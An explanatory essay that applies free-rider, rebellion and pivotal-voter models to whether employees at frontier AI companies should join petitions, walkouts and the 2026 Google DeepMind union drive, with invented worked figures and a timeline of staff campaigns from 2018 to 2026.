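# Individual incentives to join safety-motivated collective action at AI companies

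## The choice one employee faces

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose AI unit Google DeepMind makes Gemini; and Meta. They are now large employers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cites LinkedIn headcounts from July 2026 of about 5,600 people at Anthropic and a little over 10,000 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

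Since 2018, employees of AI companies have repeatedly tried to change how their employers build AI and who gets to use it. Some acted alone, but more often they took collective action, meaning action by several people for a shared aim. Whether any one employee has good reason to join is not obvious, because the result depends on what many other people do.

Collective action at AI companies takes three main forms. In a petition or open letter, staff sign a request to a company or a government. In a stoppage, staff withhold their work by walking out, refusing a particular project or resigning together. In unionisation, workers ask the company to recognise a trade union, which then negotiates for a bargaining unit. The bargaining unit is the group of workers the union would represent, and its members vote on whether the union is recognised.

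One campaign at Google in spring 2026 drew on all three. In late April the company agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that more than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. Members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind's London office voted to seek recognition, and the union spoke of "research strikes" in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini.

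Accounts differ on how much leverage staff have over their employers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes top researchers as so scarce that the most elite command pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and reports that staff say they helped push OpenAI towards accepting regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology. But current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened the leverage staff had in 2018. Both accounts could be right if leverage is now concentrated among a few researchers whom a company cannot replace. In that case, one of these researchers would influence the company more by joining than another employee would.

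### What "safety-motivated" covers

One worry is that people will lose control of AI systems, either because the systems' goals diverge from what their developers intended or because the systems design their own successors faster than people can follow. This worry motivated Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 statement that asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of rival companies signed it.

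Some employees object to how people use AI that works as intended, especially in war and surveillance. In the letter "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI staff backed Anthropic's refusal to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous warfare (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over similar concerns (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026). The union drive at DeepMind grew out of Google's decision in 2025 to drop a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. The workers also demand a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent ethics body (Communication Workers Union, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026).

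Staff have also campaigned for the freedom to raise such concerns. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* covers a 2024 letter on this subject. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) describes how DeepMind researchers challenged a contract clause that bans them for life from disparaging the company.

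People who care about one of these aims do not always care about the others. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) distinguishes Sofia Liguori, who left over military contracts, from researchers who quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. Liguori fits that division only loosely, because in her letter to colleagues she also condemned the race to deploy AI agents. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a current DeepMind employee in London says that people in the United States seem to worry more about existential risk than about military contracts, but this is one person's impression.

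Even people who sign the same text disagree. Among the OpenAI staff who signed Pacing the Frontier, Leo Gao wrote that survival requires a coordinated slowdown, Dean Ball did not know whether one would ever be necessary, and a colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping, as thezvi records. Some of their colleagues presumably think that slower progress would do more harm than good, and would be glad if the statement had no effect.

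### The participation condition

Suppose that staff pressure leads a company to keep its models out of autonomous weapons. An employee who kept quiet lives under the same policy as one who risked a job for it, and so does someone who dislikes it. The policy is a public good, a benefit that people receive whether or not they helped to produce it. Free riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to do the work and take the risks of producing it. The economists Mancur Olson and Gordon Tullock argued that the temptation to free ride keeps most people out of large collective efforts.

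To see when joining makes sense in spite of this, compare what an employee can expect from each choice. Call the value of success B, the private reward for joining d and the private cost c. If the action succeeds with probability P₁ when the employee joins, joining is worth P₁B + d − c. If it succeeds with probability P₀ when the employee stays out, staying out is worth P₀B. The first is larger than the second when (P₁ − P₀)B + d is larger than c. Writing p for P₁ − P₀ gives the participation condition:

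pB + d > c

The term p is the chance that the employee's contribution is pivotal, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. An employee can be almost sure that a petition will succeed and still have a p close to zero, because it would succeed anyway. The same is true of a petition that is almost sure to fail. The term also includes the chance that the employee changes the outcome by bringing in others who would otherwise have stayed out.

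B is the value the employee places on success, including any weight they give to other people's lives. It measures the difference between this particular action succeeding and failing, which may be much smaller than the value of solving the underlying problem. If Pacing the Frontier had got everything it asked for, the world would have had better tools for slowing AI development but would not yet have had safe AI.

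An employee who joins receives the reward d whether or not the action succeeds. It may be the respect of colleagues or the relief of having acted on a conviction. Liguori told Steinhorn about losing all motivation for the daily work, and felt too ashamed to keep working for Google. For someone in that position, leaving brings a reward even if the contracts don't change.

The employee also bears the cost c whatever the result. It includes time, lost pay, career damage and the risk of dismissal. Organisers can lower it by letting people sign anonymously, as We Will Not Be Divided did, according to Axios. Employers can also raise it. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took this as a sign that the company would tolerate only so much dissent, although the stated reason was a breach of trust.

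In an example with invented figures, an employee would pay $50,000 to see the company adopt a certain safety policy, so B is $50,000. A petition for the policy already has 500 names, and the employee thinks another 500 would raise the chance of success from 10 to 15 per cent. That is an average of one hundredth of a percentage point per added name, so p is 1 in 10,000 and pB is $5. Signing takes a few minutes and may irritate a manager, which the employee counts as a cost of $15. The satisfaction of signing is worth $20 to the employee. Since $5 plus $20 is more than $15, the employee signs. Without the satisfaction, the employee would not sign, because $5 is less than $15.

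Suppose organisers call a week-long walkout for the same policy. It will succeed if at least 40 of the 100 engineers who keep a service running take part, and fail otherwise. Our employee, who is one of the 100, puts the chance that exactly 39 others will join at 1 in 200, which makes pB $250. Standing with colleagues in a risky cause feels better than signing a web page, so let d be $500. But a week without pay costs $5,000, and a 1 per cent chance of losing a job worth $300,000 adds $3,000. Joining therefore has an expected cost of $8,000 and an expected benefit of $750.

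Joining the walkout gives this employee fifty times the chance of deciding the outcome that signing the petition does, but costs more than five hundred times as much. With the other figures unchanged, joining would be worthwhile only if p exceeded 15 per cent or B exceeded $1.5 million. No employee would value a better canteen that highly, but one who believes that the policy would protect a great many people might value it that much.

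### Three ways in which participation turns into results

In the example, p was calculated differently each time because the number of participants affects the chance of success differently in a petition, a walkout and a ballot. Let S(n) be the chance of success when n people take part. One more participant changes it by S(n + 1) − S(n). The employee does not know n, so p is the average of this change over all the turnouts the employee thinks possible, weighted by their likelihood. It therefore depends mainly on how steeply S rises at the turnouts the employee thinks likely.

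Employees voting in a union recognition ballot know in advance what result is needed to win. Under the British rules in force since 6 April 2026, a union wins recognition with a simple majority of the votes cast. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a government notice, explains that the law has dropped a further requirement of 40 per cent support. If 800 colleagues split 400 to 400, one more vote in favour wins recognition, but it makes no difference if they split 390 in favour and 410 against. The same rule will apply to the 1,200 or so staff in DeepMind's London office in their coming ballot.

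Union recognition may not let employees negotiate over weapons work. *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026) quotes the company as describing the unions' request as one to bargain over pay, hours and holiday. According to the employees who spoke to Steinhorn, DeepMind's legal position is that staff cannot negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on. For an employee who cares about weapons, then, the benefit B of a yes vote is the value of a policy on weapons multiplied by how much recognition would raise the chance of getting one.

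A petition has no such threshold. No rule requires a company to act at 1,000 names but not at 999, and each name adds a little pressure. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage has never been very direct, and that it works by making a controversial project more trouble than it is worth. A particular manager may well give way at some number of names, but staff don't know that number. Each further name therefore has a small chance of reaching it, and from the staff's point of view S rises gradually. The rise may be uneven, since a chief scientist's signature probably adds more than a new recruit's, and the thousandth name may add less than the tenth.

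A stoppage works only if the number of people who join reaches its success threshold, w, which was 40 in the example. If fewer join, the company reassigns tasks and carries on, and the participants still lose their pay. Biddle recounts that Liguori stopped work alone the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. Liguori resigned in October, still over Google's military contracts.

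Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand a strike, because systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need constant maintenance. If so, w might be fairly small, at least when the strikers are the people who do that maintenance. Fifty of them could matter more than 500 colleagues from other departments. But unlike the number of votes needed to win a ballot, w is not set by law, so employees deciding whether to walk out have to guess both w and how many others will join them. A petition with too few signatures may still do some good, and voting for the losing side does the voter almost no harm. Someone who joins a strike that falls short of w may lose a week's pay, or a job, without changing any policy.

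Some actions combine these forms. An open letter in which staff promise to resign unless the company gives way looks like a petition, but if the company believes the promise, the letter's force depends on whether enough of the signatories could stop work by leaving.

### Main episodes, 2018 to December 2026

The walkout of November 2018 and the threat to leave OpenAI in 2023 had aims other than safety.

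- 2018: Thousands of Google employees sign a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse aerial surveillance images, and Google declines to renew the work (Nolan recalls the episode).
- November 2018: Google employees around the world walk out over the company's handling of sexual harassment.
- November 2023: Most of OpenAI's staff threaten to leave after the board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
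- April 2024: Google employees hold sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel, and Google fires dozens of staff.
- June 2024: Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind call for protection from retaliation when they speak about AI risks, as South China Morning Post reports.
- February 2026: More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees sign We Will Not Be Divided by the evening of 26 February, by Axios' count.
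- March 2026: More than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees file a court brief in support of Anthropic, according to Nolan.
- By 5 May 2026: More than 600 Google employees sign the letter against the Pentagon deal that Nolan describes.
- May 2026: Union members at DeepMind vote by 98 per cent to seek recognition, the Communication Workers Union announces; Google declines but offers talks through a conciliation service.
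- 28 July 2026: Employees of several rival companies publish Pacing the Frontier, reported by Nolan.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and criticises its safety practices, and several colleagues who stay endorse the criticism, Curi reports.
- October 2026: Sofia Liguori resigns from DeepMind and urges colleagues to "stay human", in a letter that Biddle quotes.
- November 2026: DeepMind staff challenge the lifelong non-disparagement clause, and Google says it will ease the terms for new hires, according to International Business Times UK.
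- 1 December 2026: DeepMind's London staff are still waiting for their union ballot, Steinhorn reports.

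## Why contributing can look irrational: free riding and models of rebellion

In a company of several thousand people, p is tiny for almost everyone, so the participation condition depends mostly on what each person privately gains or loses by taking part. Olson (1965) used this kind of reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* to conclude that rational, self-interested people will not act to get what they all want unless their group is quite small or something rewards or coerces them individually. He thought this was true even when they agree completely on the aim and how to reach it.

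Olson compared such a group to an industry of many small firms. Every firm would like a higher price, and together they could raise it by producing less. But a single firm that cuts its output loses sales and barely moves the price, so they all keep producing and the price falls. Lobbying presents the same problem, because a firm would benefit from any resulting tariff or subsidy even if it didn't help pay for the campaign.

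A member might contribute anyway, fearing that holding back would lead others to do the same. Olson replied that in a large organisation nobody notices the loss of one person's dues, so nobody else changes plans. That reply is weaker where contributions are visible. If eleven members of a team of twelve sign an open letter, colleagues can easily see whose name is missing.

Olson also did not expect loyalty or ideology to solve the problem. Nation states can call on patriotism, and their citizens badly need law and order, yet no major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

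The argument applies less well to small groups. In a team of five, for example, the leader might value an outside safety audit at $30,000 and the other four might value it at $4,000 each. If the audit costs $10,000, the leader will pay for it alone and the others will benefit for free, a pattern Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. A second audit at the same price might be worth $8,000 to the leader and $3,000 to each of the others. No member would buy it alone, even though its total value of $20,000 is twice its cost. Olson expected voluntary effort in small groups to fall short of what would most benefit the group, as it does here.

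According to Wikisum's study notes, Olson called a group "privileged" if its members would gain enough from the good to provide it single-handedly. In a "latent" group, nobody would notice one missing contribution. In an "intermediate" group, others would notice, but no member would provide the whole good alone. The whole staff of a frontier AI company is a latent group for most purposes, though a safety team of ten within it may not be.

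### Selective incentives

Large groups do sometimes act, and Olson attributed this to selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that people receive only because of what they themselves did. For example, a union might give legal help only to its members. Workers then join for the legal help, and the union's power to bargain over wages is a by-product. Olson argued that large lobbying organisations attract members in the same way, and that most unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership.

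Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024) explain in *Revolutions and rational choice* that, besides money, Olson recognised social rewards, such as acceptance by a group, and psychological ones, such as self-esteem. Olson doubted that these could hold a large group together, because social pressure works only among people who meet face to face. But a company of 10,000 people consists of teams whose members meet every day, so social pressure could work within each team.

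Courtois and colleagues also discuss Samuel Popkin's study of Vietnamese peasants, who revolted against French rule in two provinces in 1930 and 1931. Other writers had blamed taxes and famine, but Popkin pointed out that a worse famine at the turn of the century had killed 30,000 people in the same area without causing widespread protest. By 1930, unlike during the earlier famine, more than 300 Communists were there to organise a revolt. In Popkin's account, religious and political movements in Vietnam won peasants over by representing them in court or getting their rents reduced, and they helped only those who joined.

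This does not explain how the organisation began. Its founders take on the early burdens before they have any rewards to offer, so the temptation to free ride should have stopped them too. Courtois and colleagues call this the first-mover paradox. One proposed answer is that founders gain prestige and influence that later members do not, although wanting to lead a movement is not enough to create one.

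If psychological satisfaction counts as a reward, researchers can explain any act afterwards by saying that the person must have found it satisfying. To test that explanation, they have to measure the expected satisfaction before the person acts.

### Tullock's model of rebellion

Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, applied Olson's reasoning to someone who can either join a rebellion or stay out of it. Courtois and colleagues reduce the model to three situations. In terms of B and c, the payoffs are:

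| Situation | Joining | Staying out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rebellion wins easily | B − c | B | −c |
| The sides are evenly matched and one person tips the balance | B − c | 0 | B − c |
| The rebellion fails badly | −c | 0 | −c |

Joining is worthwhile only in the middle row, which has probability p. The expected gain from joining is therefore pB − c, the same as in the participation condition once the private reward d is left out.

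Tullock's own version has more terms. Besides P₀ and P₁, the chances of success without and with the person, it includes:

- R, a private reward that participants receive only if the rebellion succeeds;
- F, a private penalty that they suffer only if it fails;
- q, the chance of injury while taking part, and J, the harm that the injury does;
- E, the entertainment value of taking part.

Someone who stays out can expect P₀B. Someone who joins can expect:

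P₁B + P₁R − (1 − P₁)F − qJ + E

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from joining:

pB + P₁R − (1 − P₁)F − qJ + E

This is a more detailed version of the participation condition. The private reward d is now P₁R + E, and the private cost c is (1 − P₁)F + qJ, so both depend partly on how likely the rebellion is to succeed. The public good appears in both payoffs and almost cancels out, leaving only pB. If p is close to zero, little remains except the private rewards and penalties. *Understanding the timing and outcome of the Russian Revolution* (Dempster, Ekelund and Thornton, 2023) quotes a passage in which Tullock wrote that the public good's value "falls to nearly zero" in the participant's calculation.

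An example with invented figures illustrates the sizes involved in a campaign for an independent board with the power to delay unsafe releases. An engineer at the company would pay $200,000 to see the board created, and thinks that joining would raise the chance of success from 30 to 30.05 per cent. The board would hire its staff from the campaigners, which would be worth $20,000 to the engineer. If the campaign fails, managers will pass its supporters over for promotion, at a cost of $30,000 each. Joining also carries a 10 per cent chance of a damaging quarrel with colleagues, which the engineer counts as a loss of $10,000. Being among like-minded people is worth $2,000.

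- Staying out: 0.30 × $200,000 = $60,000
- Joining: $60,100 + $6,010 − $20,985 − $1,000 + $2,000 = $46,125

The engineer is $13,875 better off staying out. The board has an expected value of $60,100 to an engineer who joins and $60,000 to one who doesn't, so joining adds only $100. If the engineer cared twice as much about the board, joining would still add only $200.

A change in the campaign's odds of success matters far more. If the campaign already had a 70 per cent chance of success, and joining still added only 0.05 points, the engineer would gain $6,125 by joining, because the reward would be more likely and the penalty less likely. With these figures, joining pays once the chance of success passes about 58 per cent.

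Successful rebels can give each other government posts, but staff who win a safety policy usually have much less to share out. Without the job on the board, the engineer would lose nearly $20,000 by joining. Tullock's model therefore implies that few people will join a campaign at an AI company if they stand to lose much by it, unless taking part is satisfying in itself. The hundreds of signatures on open letters are consistent with this, since signers usually lose little. Resignations over military contracts are harder to explain with the model, unless the people who left expected to be happier or better off elsewhere.

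As evidence for the model, Tullock noted that revolutions typically involve many people who already serve in the government they overthrow and are well placed to take over its offices (Econlib gives a summary). Dempster and colleagues make a similar case about Russia. The tsarist state's debt fell sharply relative to national income between 1894 and 1913, and income inequality was middling for the period, yet revolution came in 1917. They attribute this partly to a growing middle class that had much to gain from a change of regime and little wealth to lose. The case is hard to judge because they also give a large role to the First World War, which harmed the public and also changed private prospects. Lenin does not seem to have been counting on a reward, since he told an audience in Zurich in January 1917 that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles.

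### Surveys of people who protest

If private rewards drive participation, people's views about the public good should have little effect on whether they take part. In *Rational Choice and Rebellious Collective Action*, Muller and Opp (1986) tested this with surveys in New York City and Hamburg. They reasoned that any private rewards motivating ordinary citizens would have to be psychological, since such people cannot expect much money or power from a rebellion. They measured these rewards and the value respondents placed on the public goods at stake, and compared both with participation in rebellious political behaviour. The value placed on public goods helped explain participation, but the psychological rewards did not have the effects that the private-interest theory predicts.

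Finkel, Muller and Opp (1989), in *Personal Influence, Collective Rationality, and Mass Political Action*, followed this up in West Germany with a national sample and samples from two protest-prone communities. They tested two reasons people might not free ride. In their personal influence model, dissatisfied people protest because they believe their own participation makes a difference. In their collective rationality model, people reason that the group will fail unless everyone contributes, so they do their share. The data supported the personal influence model for both legal and illegal protest, but the collective rationality model only for legal protest.

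So people may take part partly because their own estimate of p is well above zero. It is less clear what they mean by influence. The German researchers asked how far "you personally could have an influence on politics" by, for instance, collecting signatures. Someone could answer "great influence" and mean that they would make a useful contribution, without believing that the outcome depended on it.

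Critics suspect that people form such beliefs after deciding to protest. Donald Green and Ian Shapiro attribute them to an "ideology of activism", in which people already inclined to protest claim that they and their groups have a great deal of influence. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, objected to a survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, a year after mass demonstrations there had helped bring down the East German government. Many respondents said they had believed their actions could make a difference. But by then they knew the protests had worked, and Lohmann doubted they would have given the same answers after a failure.

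Lohmann added that people may be right to believe they could be pivotal, at least in a small group. In one worked example, a revolt succeeds if at least three of ten people join, and each person's cost of joining is equally likely to be anything between zero and the full value of success. If everyone whose cost is below 28 per cent of that value joins, each person has a 28 per cent chance of being pivotal, which happens when exactly two of the other nine join. Nobody would then do better by following a different rule. The same is true if nobody joins, since one rebel alone would achieve nothing. Lohmann conceded that this reasoning makes crowds of thousands or millions much harder to explain.

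In *Rational choice and the dynamics of collective political action*, Finkel and Muller (1998) interviewed the same people twice to find out which comes first, the belief or the protest. The first round, in the winter of 1987–88, covered 714 West German adults, and 377 of them gave a second interview two years later. Respondents reported which of 13 activities they had taken part in, from signing petitions to confronting the police. They also rated their dissatisfaction with government policy, the chances that group action would succeed, their personal influence, and the downsides and private rewards they expected.

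Dissatisfaction, expected group success and personal influence in the first interview all predicted protest over the next two years. When Finkel and Muller multiplied the three together, none of them added predictive power beyond the product. This resembles pB, in which a high value of success matters little if the person has no influence. On a common scale, the product had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.22 for past protest and 0.02 for a set of social and psychological rewards. People protested less if they expected high costs and more if they belonged to groups that encouraged protest.

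People did rationalise, but mainly in their answers about rewards. Those who had protested before the first interview were more likely at the second to say that standing up for their beliefs would feel good, but those who expected that feeling at the first interview were no more likely to protest later. Belief in one's own influence made protest more likely, and protesting also strengthened that belief.

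These results count against the strict form of Tullock's theory, although all the measures together explained only about a fifth of the variation in protest. Around half the sample reported no protest activity, and the scale weighted signing a petition the same as clashing with the police. The study is therefore probably a better guide to who signs petitions than to who risks their job.

George Klosko raised a different objection in Klosko, Muller and Opp (1987), arguing that a model in which people act for the sake of public goods is not a rational-choice explanation. Finkel and Muller say this objection rests on the view that a false belief in one's own influence has no place in a theory of rational action, and they answer that people can act rationally on mistaken beliefs. That may be a good defence of the theory, but it does not help an employee decide whether to join. If colleagues join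 because they overestimate p, their mistake explains why they joined but gives no one else a reason to join.

### Where AI safety departs from the standard case

In Olson's standard case, the people who could act are also the ones who would gain. Workers who want higher wages, for example, would all be better off if all of them contributed. At an AI company, most of the people a safety policy would protect work somewhere else, and the staff may be worse off under it. Suppose that delaying a release would cost each of 5,000 employees $20,000 in share value, and that each values the extra personal safety at $5,000. Employees who care only about themselves would oppose the delay even if they could decide together. Getting everyone to commit at once would not help, because free riding is not the obstacle.

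If each employee would also give up $16,000 to protect people outside the company, the delay is worth $21,000 to each of them and costs each $20,000, so they all want it. Olson's free-rider problem then returns, because each would prefer that colleagues do the campaigning. Olson regarded altruism as exceptional where economic interests are at stake, and thought his theory not particularly useful for studying philanthropic groups. Some AI employees resemble members of such a group, at least when they act on safety.

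Concern for outsiders raises B but does not change p. The engineer in the first version of the safety-board example would join only if B reached about $28 million, and hardly anyone would pay that much for their own protection alone.

For a few researchers, p is not small. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015) explains that Tullock expected threats to a dictator to come from powerful insiders and almost never from the general public. Insiders also have to coordinate, but each has enough influence to make the attempt worthwhile. A chief executive who depends on a handful of scientists may be in a similar position to the dictator.

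If the odds are again 30 per cent at first, but a senior researcher's support for the safety board raises them to 40 per cent, the researcher gains $11,000 by joining, with every other figure the same as the engineer's. But senior people usually have more to lose. If failure would cost this researcher more than about $48,000 in pay or standing, staying out is again the better choice, and the most highly paid researchers could lose far more.

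## How likely one vote is to decide a union ballot

A senior researcher and a new recruit each have one vote in a union ballot, even though the senior researcher may have more influence over the chief executive. The chance that one vote decides the result depends on how everyone else votes. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem in national elections since the 1950s. Their methods also apply to the ballot that DeepMind's London staff are waiting for, which has about a thousand voters instead of millions.

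### The pivotal-voter model

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs weighed the costs and benefits of voting. Voting takes time, and in a large electorate one vote hardly ever changes the result, so Downs had trouble explaining why so many people vote.

In *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (1968), William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added the satisfaction people get from voting regardless of who wins, such as from having done their duty. Their formula for the net reward is R = pB − C + D, where D is that satisfaction. This is the participation condition in slightly different letters.

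To put a number on p, suppose that n colleagues will vote and that each votes yes with probability q, independently of the others. A supporter's vote wins the ballot if the colleagues tie. Four colleagues who are each as likely to vote yes as no can vote in 16 equally likely ways, and 6 of those are ties, so the chance is 37.5 per cent. For any even n, the chance of a tie is:

P(tie) = C(n, n/2) × q^(n/2) × (1 − q)^(n/2)

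C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose which half of the colleagues vote yes. The rest of the formula is the probability of any one of those ways. When n is large, the result is very close to:

√(2/(πn)) × [4q(1 − q)]^(n/2)

The square root falls slowly as the electorate grows, halving when the number of voters quadruples. The bracket equals 1 if q is exactly one half. At any other q it is below 1, and raising it to the power of n/2 makes it tiny. With 600 other voters, the results are:

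| Chance that each colleague votes yes | Chance of a 300–300 tie |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3% |
| 52% | 2.0% |
| 55% | 0.16% |
| 60% | about 1 in 6 million |

If everyone knew that support stood at 60 per cent, a supporter could stay at home without worrying about the result.

An employee who cannot tell whether the number of other voters will be odd or even should halve the figures in the table, because a yes vote is decisive only if the other votes are tied, which requires an even number. If 601 colleagues split 300 to 301 against the union, one more yes vote only produces a tie, and the union needs a majority. An opponent should also halve the figures, because a no vote matters only if the union would otherwise win by exactly one vote, which requires an odd number of other voters.

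### Uncertainty about how colleagues will vote

No employee knows q to within a percentage point. Colleagues also read the same news and emails from management, so a report about a new military contract could move a hundred votes in the same direction. A better estimate of p must average over all the values q might take.

This average chance of a tie is roughly f(1/2)/n, where f(q) is the employee's probability density for q. I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer (1975) found this approximation in *Estimating the Efficacy of a Vote*, and Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild (1981) reached the same result in *A Note on the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote*.

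Counting the possible results shows why. Someone with no idea about q should treat every number of yes votes from 0 to 600 as equally likely. Only one of these 601 numbers is a tie, so the chance of a tie is 1 in 601. If q is instead equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the number of yes votes will probably fall between 240 and 360. One of those roughly 120 likely results is a tie, so the chance is about 1 in 120. The formula gives the same result, since belief spread evenly over a range 0.2 wide has a density of 1/0.2 = 5, and 5/600 is 1 in 120. Allowing for the possibility of an odd number of voters lowers p to about 1 in 240.

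Under this approach, doubling the number of voters halves the chance of a tie, whereas if q were fixed at one half, it would fall by only about 30 per cent. But uncertainty can also raise p. An employee who was sure that q was 0.55 would expect a tie once in about 630 ballots, far less often than an employee who thought q could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

The chance of a tie depends mostly on whether an even split is plausible. If the employee thinks support lies between 55 and 75 per cent, the chance drops to roughly 1 in 17,000. Suppose recognition is worth $3,000 to this employee. After halving the chance because an odd number of votes cannot tie, the expected benefit of voting, pB, is about 9 cents, compared with $12.50 for a colleague who thinks support lies between 40 and 60 per cent. Neither sum is large, but voting takes only a few minutes, and a slight sense of duty would be enough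 to get the first employee to vote.

### If everyone else stayed at home

Downs recognized an objection to abstaining because p is small: if everyone did so, a single vote would decide the ballot. The chance of being pivotal depends on turnout, and turnout depends on what people think that chance is, so a consistent answer has to determine both together.

Suppose that 1,200 employees are evenly divided and know it. Each values their side winning at $5,000 and the time and trouble of voting at $100, and gets no satisfaction from voting itself. Voting is then worthwhile if the chance that one vote decides the ballot is above 2 per cent. It is above 2 per cent as long as fewer than about 400 others vote, so turnout would settle near 400. If the employees knew only that support was somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent, turnout would settle at about 125, because the chance of deciding the ballot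 would fall faster as more people voted.

It therefore makes no sense for everyone to abstain when voting takes little effort, but the objection doesn't show that p is large when hundreds of people do vote. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal showed in *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty* (1985) that in a very large electorate whose members are unsure how burdensome voting is for each other, almost the only people who vote are those for whom the satisfaction of voting makes up for the burden. A company ballot is much smaller, but an employee deciding whether to vote should still start from the likely turnout, not the turnout there would be if everyone reasoned the same way.

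### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Google's abandoned weapons pledge was one reason for the drive, but two organisers told Steinhorn that much of the impetus came from the Israeli military's use of DeepMind technology in Gaza. The organisers stay anonymous, partly to imitate a Serbian student movement that had no public leaders. The employees want an ethics body, a right to refuse projects, and Google's withdrawal from its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED.

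In May, Google declined to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite jointly. Muvija M explains that the two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, and could agree to extend that period. The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal that can require an employer to recognise a union.

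John Chadfield, a national officer of the Communication Workers Union, complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a box-ticking exercise. Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had listened to employees who wanted a union and those who opposed one, and had acted in good faith throughout. Bot Mutiny reports both statements. As of 1 December, Steinhorn reported that a vote was coming soon but gave no date.

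Reports differ on how many people would vote. Steinhorn gives 1,200, apparently meaning everyone in the London office. The Communication Workers Union said in May that there were "over 1,000 workers". WIRED's reporter, who saw the application, gave a figure of roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. The lower figure is probably closer to the size of the unit the unions have proposed, and both could be right if that unit leaves out part of the office.

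Whether the unit has 1,000 or 1,200 people hardly affects p. If half the staff vote, the chance of a tie under the 40-to-60 assumption is 1 in 100 for the smaller unit and 1 in 120 for the larger. Who belongs to the unit could matter more. People who build products may feel differently about a union from people who do basic research, so including or excluding one group would change q.

Unions and employers can spend weeks arguing over who belongs in the bargaining unit. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes such a dispute at the Wikimedia Foundation, where the same technology branch of the Communication Workers Union is organising the British staff. The two sides could not agree on how to treat managers, so the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) scheduled a hearing solely on the make-up of the unit. The CAC settled 13 such disputes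 in the year to March 2026 and accepted the union's proposal in nine, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of q for DeepMind. The 98 per cent vote in May is a poor guide because only members of the Communication Workers Union took part, and people who have already joined a union are likely to want it recognised. Nolan notes that there was no vote among employees in general.

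A committed minority can still move the result well away from a tie. Suppose 100 members in a unit of 1,000 all vote, and 98 of them vote yes. If another 400 employees vote, the ballot ties only if those 400 split 152 in favour to 248 against. An employee who expects the non-members to divide evenly should therefore expect the yes side to win comfortably and p to be close to zero. An employee who suspects that most non-members are unenthusiastic about unions should take a tie more seriously. Unions are rare in the industry. Steinhorn cites American figures showing that 3.7 per cent of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to one, against 10 per cent in other occupations.

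### What the British rules do to a vote and an abstention

The CAC received the DeepMind application two weeks after 30 October 2026, so the ballot comes under the new rules. For applications received from that date, the union needs only a majority of those voting, according to the official guidance, *Statutory Recognition*. The old rules also required 40 per cent support in the whole bargaining unit.

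In a unit of 1,200, the old rule required at least 480 yes votes as well as a majority. The number of yes votes a union needs has changed as follows:

| Votes cast | Needed under the old rule | Needed now |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | union could not win | 201 |
| 600 | 480 | 301 |
| 960 | 481 | 481 |
| 1,100 | 551 | 551 |

The organisers told Steinhorn that they hope for a turnout above 50 per cent, with most of those voters in favour. If 600 people voted, they could win with 301 votes. The old rule would have required 480, so even a vote of 450 to 150 would have failed.

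The change makes a single vote much more likely to decide the ballot at moderate turnouts. With 600 other voters and support between 40 and 60 per cent, the union could expect between 240 and 360 yes votes. The old test required 480, so one more vote would not have changed the result, and a supporter's p was practically zero. Now it is about 1 in 240. At turnouts above 80 per cent the reform makes no difference, because any majority of the votes cast would also have passed the old test.

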